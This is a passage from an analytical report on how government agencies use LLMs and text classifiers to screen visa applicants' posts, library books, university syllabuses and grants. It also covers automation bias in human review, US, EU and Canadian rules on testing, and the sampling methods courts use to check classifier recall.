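The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, examined automated screening of social media in *Mixed Messages?* (2017), when US immigration officials were seeking software to vet visitors. It warned that text classifiers worked reliably only on the kind of material they had been trained for, and that they needed clear definitions of the speech they were meant to identify. It also warned that the classifiers were not accurate enough, that human coders agreed with each other too rarely, that the classifiers could harm groups already facing discrimination,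 and that people could easily evade them.

LLMs have answered much of the first objection. An agency no longer needs to train a new model for each platform or subject, and a single model can read many languages, but the agency still needs to test the model on each kind of text. LLMs have also become much better at using indirect clues. GPT-4, for example, inferred people's politics from Bible quotations. An LLM is also more likely than a keyword list to catch a misspelled slur.

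The objection about definitions still applies in full, because it concerns the agency rather than the software. The problem has become worse in one respect, because an official can now put "hostile attitudes" in a prompt and get fluent answers without deciding what counts. Someone training a classifier in 2017 had to collect examples, and would soon have had to make that decision.

Better models also can't make people agree about contested terms or restore context that the agency never collected. The audits of reclaimed slurs and of Hindi and Arabic described earlier show that some groups still face much higher error rates, although newer models may have narrowed those gaps. People can also still evade screening of public posts by deleting them. LLMs have therefore done most to address the objection that classifiers are inaccurate on ordinary, complete texts, but visa screening often depends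 on incomplete ones.

### Library books

In 2023, a new Iowa law required schools to remove library books that described sex acts. Popular Science reported in August that an administrator in the Mason City district had asked ChatGPT whether each book on a list of often-challenged books contained a description or depiction of a sex act. The district removed 19 books. The administrator said it was not feasible to read every book.

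ChatGPT received the titles but not the books, so it was not classifying their text. It answered from whatever its training data contained, which might be a great deal for a famous novel and almost nothing for an obscure one. The district also asked only about books that people had already challenged, so the method could not find other books that broke the law.

This category is much easier to check than "supports terrorism" because, apart from some borderline scenes, a book either contains such a passage or it doesn't. A current LLM can read a whole novel and quote the passage it relies on. A librarian could then check the quotation in a minute and correct a wrong flag. To catch misses, someone would still have to read some of the books the model cleared.

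### University courses

Texas universities began auditing their courses in September 2025, after a secretly recorded video of a children's literature class that discussed gender identity caused a political outcry. Officials at the Texas A&M system said the problem was that the course did not match its catalogue description, and that students should know what they were signing up for. A spokesperson for a conservative think tank gave a broader reason for similar reviews elsewhere in the state, saying in The College Fix's *Texas conservatives defend decision for DEI audit of UT System's gender studies* that lawmakers wanted to restore free speech, merit and open inquiry and to end "ideological indoctrination".

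The Texas A&M system uses OpenAI software to search syllabuses and course descriptions. When the university system's chief strategy officer, Korry Castillo, asked the software how many courses at one university discussed feminism, the number changed each time Castillo reworded the question, according to emails obtained by The Texas Tribune (2025). Castillo wondered whether the tool was learning from earlier queries or whether the requests needed "fine tuning". A colleague warned of "an inherent risk of inaccuracy" that training could reduce but probably not remove.

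Castillo had run a simple consistency test, and the tool failed it. The emails don't show how large the differences were or which answer was most accurate. Some of the variation could have come from the wording of the questions, since a course that "discusses" feminism need not be "about" it. The university could learn more by giving the model one syllabus at a time with a written definition, then rewording the prompt and counting how many labels change.

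The linguist Emily Bender told The Texas Tribune that such systems only predict likely next words and do not reason or understand. Her description of how a model produces answers doesn't establish how often they are wrong, so the university has to measure that on its own syllabuses. A spokesman said that the university was testing the tool's accuracy and repeatability, and that people would make any decisions about courses.

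Another problem is what the tool measures. A search for feminism finds courses on that subject, but the regents' new rule covers courses that could be seen as advocating "race and gender ideology". The audit was originally meant to find courses that did not match their catalogue entries, which would instead require comparing each syllabus with the published description, whatever the subject. A syllabus that mentions a topic also does not reveal how the lecturer teaches it, as T. Philip Nichols, an education researcher, pointed out.

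The university has not released the search terms, so outsiders can't judge whether the terms fit any of these purposes. Castillo told colleagues that they would receive the terms in person or by phone rather than by email. As of late September, the chancellor had not made the review's criteria public either, according to The Texas Tribune.

At Texas State University, administrators flagged 280 courses for wording they did not consider neutral, including one on Chinese-English translation. A spokesman would not explain how they had chosen the courses, so it is unclear whether a classifier was involved. Lecturers received a prompt for an AI writing assistant to find language signalling advocacy and suggest replacements. As with the edited NIH summaries, such replacements can change a description without changing the work. Administrators suggested renaming "Combating Racism in Healthcare" to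 "Race and Public Health in America". If the lecturer does so but teaches the same material, students may know less about what they are signing up for.

PEN America, which campaigns for free expression, has since reported cancelled courses, altered syllabuses and a philosophy class at Texas A&M that could not assign Plato. These outcomes don't show that AI selected the courses, since administrators were also reading syllabuses. The university could clear this up by publishing which courses its tool flagged, the question that produced each flag, and what the human reviewer decided.

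## Human review and legal duties to test

Agencies often answer doubts about a classifier by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. NIH, the British benefits department and the Texas A&M system have all said something like this. This answers the doubts only if the reviewer rejects most of the wrong flags and keeps most of the correct ones. An agency can measure both, just as it can measure the classifier's errors.

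### Experiments on people who receive advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that rely on human oversight, and compared them with research on how people use algorithmic advice. Most of the research suggested that people judge such advice badly. Police in London, for example, believed a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overruled risk scores, but typically to detain defendants who would have been released based on their scores, and they did this more often when the defendant was Black.

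The usual remedies for automation bias did not help much. The bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the system, and explanations sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more. Green concludes that requiring human oversight gives false comfort and lets agencies blame junior staff for a bad system.

Three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, tested whether people follow an algorithm's advice more than a human expert's, and none found that they did. Participants had to make a decision about teachers after receiving a prediction of the teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. The results don't show that participants were good at spotting bad advice, because they might have trusted both sources too much.

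The second experiment also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when it concerned a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. This pattern, which the researchers call selective adherence, did not appear in the third experiment, whose participants were civil servants. The researchers suggest that these participants were more alert because the experiment took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud. If reviewers adhere selectively, they will correct wrong flags for some groups and confirm them for others, so an agency has to compare error rates between groups again after the review.

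There is also evidence that experienced staff can catch errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied an American child-protection hotline where a technical fault had made some risk scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. They knew what the caller had reported and could look at the family's records, so they had grounds for disagreeing with a score. The study also cites research in which complex tasks and time pressure increased people's reliance on software, and having to answer for a decision reduced it.

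Most of this research concerned predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which a judge can't look up. Checking a DEI flag is easier in one respect, because the abstract and the codebook contain everything needed to apply the rule. But people who label text are also easily influenced. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 people to label excerpts from community discussions, including 200 about vaccination and the pandemic in New York. Five people labelled each excerpt, and the majority decided its label. Some participants saw labels suggested by an LLM, and others worked unaided.

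| New York excerpts, GPT-4 | Unaided | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that the majority also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's F1 score, with the majority's labels as the benchmark | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Excerpts labelled "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

The suggestions made people more confident but not faster. Knowing that the suggestions came from AI made little difference.

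The unaided labels were not necessarily right, since people agreed only poorly to moderately on this task, and some suggestions may have reminded them of a label they had overlooked. The participants were also crowdworkers, and Schroeder and colleagues note that specialists might be harder to sway. Still, the second row shows a serious problem for validation. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, and its score rose only because people had seen those labels before making the benchmark. An agency that has staff check a model's labels, then uses the checked labels to measure the model's accuracy, will get an inflated figure.

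Two recent trials tested AI advice on people who do casework. In Los Angeles, caseworkers answered difficult questions like those their clients ask. Those working unaided got 49% right. Others saw chatbot suggestions, which the researchers had set to be between 53% and 100% accurate. Caseworkers answered better when the suggestions were more accurate, but wrong suggestions caused mistakes. In the other trial, examiners worked on real past cases, some with an AI system that helped them establish the facts. Those who used it rated it highly, and its results looked much better than the historical record. But examiners randomly assigned to use it were no better or faster than those who worked without it. Staff satisfaction and a favourable comparison with past results are therefore weak evidence that a review process works.

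### What a reviewer needs

The classifier in the earlier example flags 1,400 of 10,000 grants, 450 of them correctly, and misses another 50. The table shows what is left on the list after different kinds of review.

| Review of the 1,400 flags | Correct flags left | Wrong flags left | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 450 | 950 | 32% | 90% |
| Rejects half at random | 225 | 475 | 32% | 45% |
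| Rejects 80% of wrong flags and 10% of correct ones | 405 | 190 | 68% | 81% |
| Makes no mistakes | 450 | 0 | 100% | 90% |

Review can raise precision a great deal, but recall cannot go above 90%, because the 50 missed grants never reach the reviewer. Any correct flag the reviewer rejects by mistake lowers recall further. To find more of its targets, an agency has to flag more documents before the review or have someone read documents the classifier did not flag.

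*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes auditing reviewers at random and recording how often each one overrules the system. An official who approves flags faster than anyone could read the files is not reviewing them. The rate of overruling is harder to interpret. The reviewer in the second row makes the list no more accurate despite overruling half the flags, a rate that could be mistaken for independence. If a classifier's precision were 98%, a conscientious reviewer would rarely overrule it. The agency has to know roughly how many flags are wrong before it can tell whether a reviewer rejects too few.

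To reject the right flags, the reviewer needs at least the text that the codebook applies to. If the rule concerns a project's stated aims, and the aims appear only in the proposal, a reviewer who sees only the abstract has to guess. The reviewer also needs the codebook. Without it, the reviewer can only ask whether a flag seems reasonable, and for a category as vague as DEI the answer will usually be yes.

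Reading 1,400 grants at 15 minutes each would take one person 350 hours, or about nine weeks. At 30 seconds each, it would take about 12 hours, but the reviewer would have time for little more than a glance at the model's explanation. If the agency can't spare nine weeks, it could use a stricter cut-off and review the shorter list properly.

Reviewers need the authority to reject a flag as much as they need time to examine it. DOGE overruled the acting head of the humanities endowment when he recommended keeping grants, so his knowledge of the field did not save them. Formal authority may also have little effect if officials have to justify every rejected flag to a superior but can approve one with a click, or if they get into trouble only for letting a targeted grant through.

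The agency should hide the flag from reviewers in some cases. Suppose it picks 400 flagged grants at random and shows reviewers the flag on half of them. It mixes the other half with unflagged grants and shows no flags. If reviewers put 60% of the 200 grants with visible flags in the category and 32% of the 200 with hidden flags, seeing the flag raised the share by 28 percentage points, give or take nine. The unflagged grants keep reviewers from assuming that every grant in the pile was flagged, and may reveal a few that the classifier missed.

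### What American agencies must test

Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and to get public approval for that justification. US federal policy requires some of this documentation but not the public approval. The rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), a memorandum that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued on 3 April 2025, the day after DOGE began sending termination letters to humanities grantees.

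The main duties apply to "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil liberties or access to government programmes. OMB presumes this for many uses, including:

- deciding who can get or keep a benefit, detecting benefit fraud and imposing penalties
- assessing the risk posed by foreigners who seek to enter or stay in the country
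- monitoring social media for law enforcement.

Grant screening is not on the list. It could still meet the general definition, which covers organisations as well as individuals, if an agency cancelled grants largely because a model had flagged them. An agency might argue that the flag isn't a principal basis because its staff make the decisions. OMB partly anticipates this argument by stating that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. The agency's argument would be much stronger if it could show that its reviewers often reject mistaken flags.

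Keyword lists appear to be exempt from the testing duties, because OMB's definition of AI excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules." OMB also says that no system is too simple to count as AI, so a logistic regression that learned its weights from labelled grants would be covered. The Senate committee's list of 699 terms apparently would not be covered if an agency adopted it, although a keyword list can do just as much damage.

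Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes and complete an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. The agency must then monitor the system, train the staff who use it, and offer people a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. If the agency can't inspect a commercial model, it must test it another way, such as by submitting queries and examining the answers, which DOGE could have done with ChatGPT in an afternoon.

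OMB lets the agency decide what counts as a sufficient test. It does not ask for a hand-coded benchmark, precision, recall or error rates for different groups. The impact assessment must describe any data about legally protected groups, where applicable, and any planned measures against unlawful discrimination, but an agency could do both without measuring the classifier's errors.

An agency can also avoid the duties. Its chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risks or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if that officer approves them, though the agency must apply the safeguards where practicable and let people opt out where possible. The memorandum gives the public no enforceable rights, so a grantee could not sue merely because an agency had skipped the test.

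Outsiders also cannot learn much from the agencies' public inventories of AI uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) includes a multiple-choice question about whether testing took place but no field for the results. Agencies must list any demographic variables that a model uses as inputs, but a classifier can treat tribal colleges unfairly without using any. Agencies must also publish summaries of waivers. They may withhold sensitive uses from the inventory, but not to hide mistakes or avoid embarrassment.

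Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system. FedScoop reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done, but not all replied. The table shows some of the results, which FedScoop published in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

| Agency | What it reported |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; withdrew four others from deployment |
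| Labor | Had paused or ended any use that fell short |
| State | Two high-impact uses, with no information on an appeal process for either |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |
| National Science Foundation | No high-impact uses |
| Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice | No updated inventory, and no reply to FedScoop |

The rules evidently had some effect at Veterans Affairs. Energy may have been right to reclassify its two uses, since both were versions of Microsoft's general-purpose assistant. Most agencies did not mention waivers, though FedScoop describes one in use at Energy for a document search tool. But the agencies with nothing new to show included those responsible for much of the screening described earlier. Homeland Security had been under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, although one researcher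 pointed out that agencies had known about the deadline for a year.

The health department's 2025 inventory lists the Palantir grant screening described earlier and a similar tool for job descriptions, according to FedScoop's *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’*. The department marked few of its uses as high-impact, and it is unclear whether these two were among them. If they were not, the memorandum did not require the department to test them.

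### European and Canadian rules

The European Union's AI Act of 2024, which provides for fines on companies that break it, lists "high-risk" uses of AI, several of which involve reading what people have written. They include deciding whether someone qualifies for essential public benefits, or whether to reduce or reclaim them; in migration, assessing the risk a person poses and helping officials examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits; and in law enforcement, judging how reliable evidence is and, within limits, assessing the risk that someone will offend. The list doesn't include cancelling a university's research grant.

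The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to test them before use, against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. The test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The Act doesn't prescribe a method, but the developer of a text classifier would probably need documents that people had labelled carefully to meet that standard. The developer must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use and, when appropriate, how it performs for particular groups. The instructions go to the agency using the system, so the public may never see these figures. The public part of the EU's register of high-risk systems omits those used for law enforcement and migration.

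The Act can exempt systems that only perform a preparatory step, and an agency might argue that flagging is such a step. But the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile individuals, as a tool that scores a visa applicant's posts presumably does. Like the American policy, the Act seems to exclude simple keyword lists, because it isn't meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written by people.

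The Act also requires that reviewers be able to overrule a system and remain aware of automation bias. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns these duties into questions for employers, such as whether more than one person oversees each case and whether the interface discourages over-reliance. Most of these questions would also suit a benefits office. But an employer could answer them all well without knowing how many wrong recommendations its reviewers catch. Also, in the research that Green reviewed, awareness alone did not eliminate automation bias.

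As passed, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026, but gave public authorities until August 2030 to comply for systems already on the market by the 2026 date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for the uses listed here until December 2027 at the latest. An agency should therefore check the amended text before relying on the 2026 date.

Of the three, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers the widest range of systems. It applies to federal systems that help officials make decisions about clients, as well as those that replace the officials, and it includes rule-based systems, so it would probably cover a keyword list used to choose which grants to cancel. The department must complete a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels, and publish the result. It must also test for unintended bias before use. Above the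 lowest level, qualified experts must review the system, and the department must publish their review or a plain-language summary of it. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision.

| | United States | European Union | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded benchmark | Not specified | Not specified, but test data must meet quality standards | Not specified |
| Error rates by group | Not required | To be stated when appropriate | Bias testing, but no set error rates |
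| Publication | That testing took place, but not the results | Entry in a register, partly closed to the public | Impact assessment and expert review or summary |
| Keyword lists | Apparently excluded | Apparently excluded | Included |
| Cancelling research grants | Only if the AI output is a principal basis | Not listed as high-risk | Probably covered |

None of these rules sets a minimum precision or recall, with good reason, because the right figure for finding suicidal claimants would be wrong for cancelling grants. A rule could still require agencies to publish their figures and how they obtained them, so that the people affected could argue about whether the figures were good enough.

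### How litigants check discarded documents

American courts have more experience with testing text classifiers than regulators do. In a lawsuit, one side may have to give the other every relevant document from a collection of several million emails. In 2012 Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, approved the use of a trained classifier to find such documents in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. The plan included checking a random sample of 2,399 documents that the classifier had discarded.

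A 2018 order in an antitrust case about chicken prices required each party using a classifier to draw a sample of 3,000 documents: 500 that its reviewers had marked relevant, 500 they had marked irrelevant, and 2,000 that the software had excluded before anyone read them. A person who knew the subject then labelled all 3,000 without being told which group each came from. The parties used the results to estimate recall. Under the order, a recall of about 70% to 80% was consistent with a good review but not enough to prove one.

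A low error rate among discarded documents doesn't guarantee high recall. Suppose a company discards 90,000 documents, and a random sample of 2,000 of them includes 20 relevant ones. That 1% rate implies that the company missed about 900 relevant documents in total. Its recall is about 90% if it found 8,000 relevant documents (8,000 of 8,900), but only about 40% if it found 600 (600 of 1,500). An agency that reported "99% of the unflagged grants were correctly left alone" could likewise have high or low recall.

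Agencies could adopt much of this immediately. They could write down the test before running it, sample both the items the classifier flagged and those it didn't, and have someone label the sample without seeing earlier decisions. The work required is modest. Labelling 3,000 grant abstracts at five minutes each would take 250 hours.

The opponent would be harder to reproduce. The other side in a lawsuit has lawyers, knows about the search and wants to find faults in it. The parties often agree on a method, or one side chooses its own, and a judge gets involved only if there is a dispute. But the possibility of a dispute gives both sides a reason to keep records. Humanities grantees had no chance to dispute the method beforehand, since they learned of ChatGPT's role only after they had lost their grants and sued.

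Recall, the measure litigants concentrate on, is the wrong one for many agencies. Litigants focus on it because a missed document can deprive the other side of evidence, while a wrongly flagged document usually takes some reading time and can be removed by a lawyer before anything is handed over. When a flag leads to a cancelled grant or a refused visa, wrong flags do the most harm, and a classifier with 80% recall could still be wrong about most of the people it selects. An agency that borrowed the lawyers' protocol would have to label far more of its flagged documents than the chicken case required, and set a limit on wrong flags before it acted on any flags.
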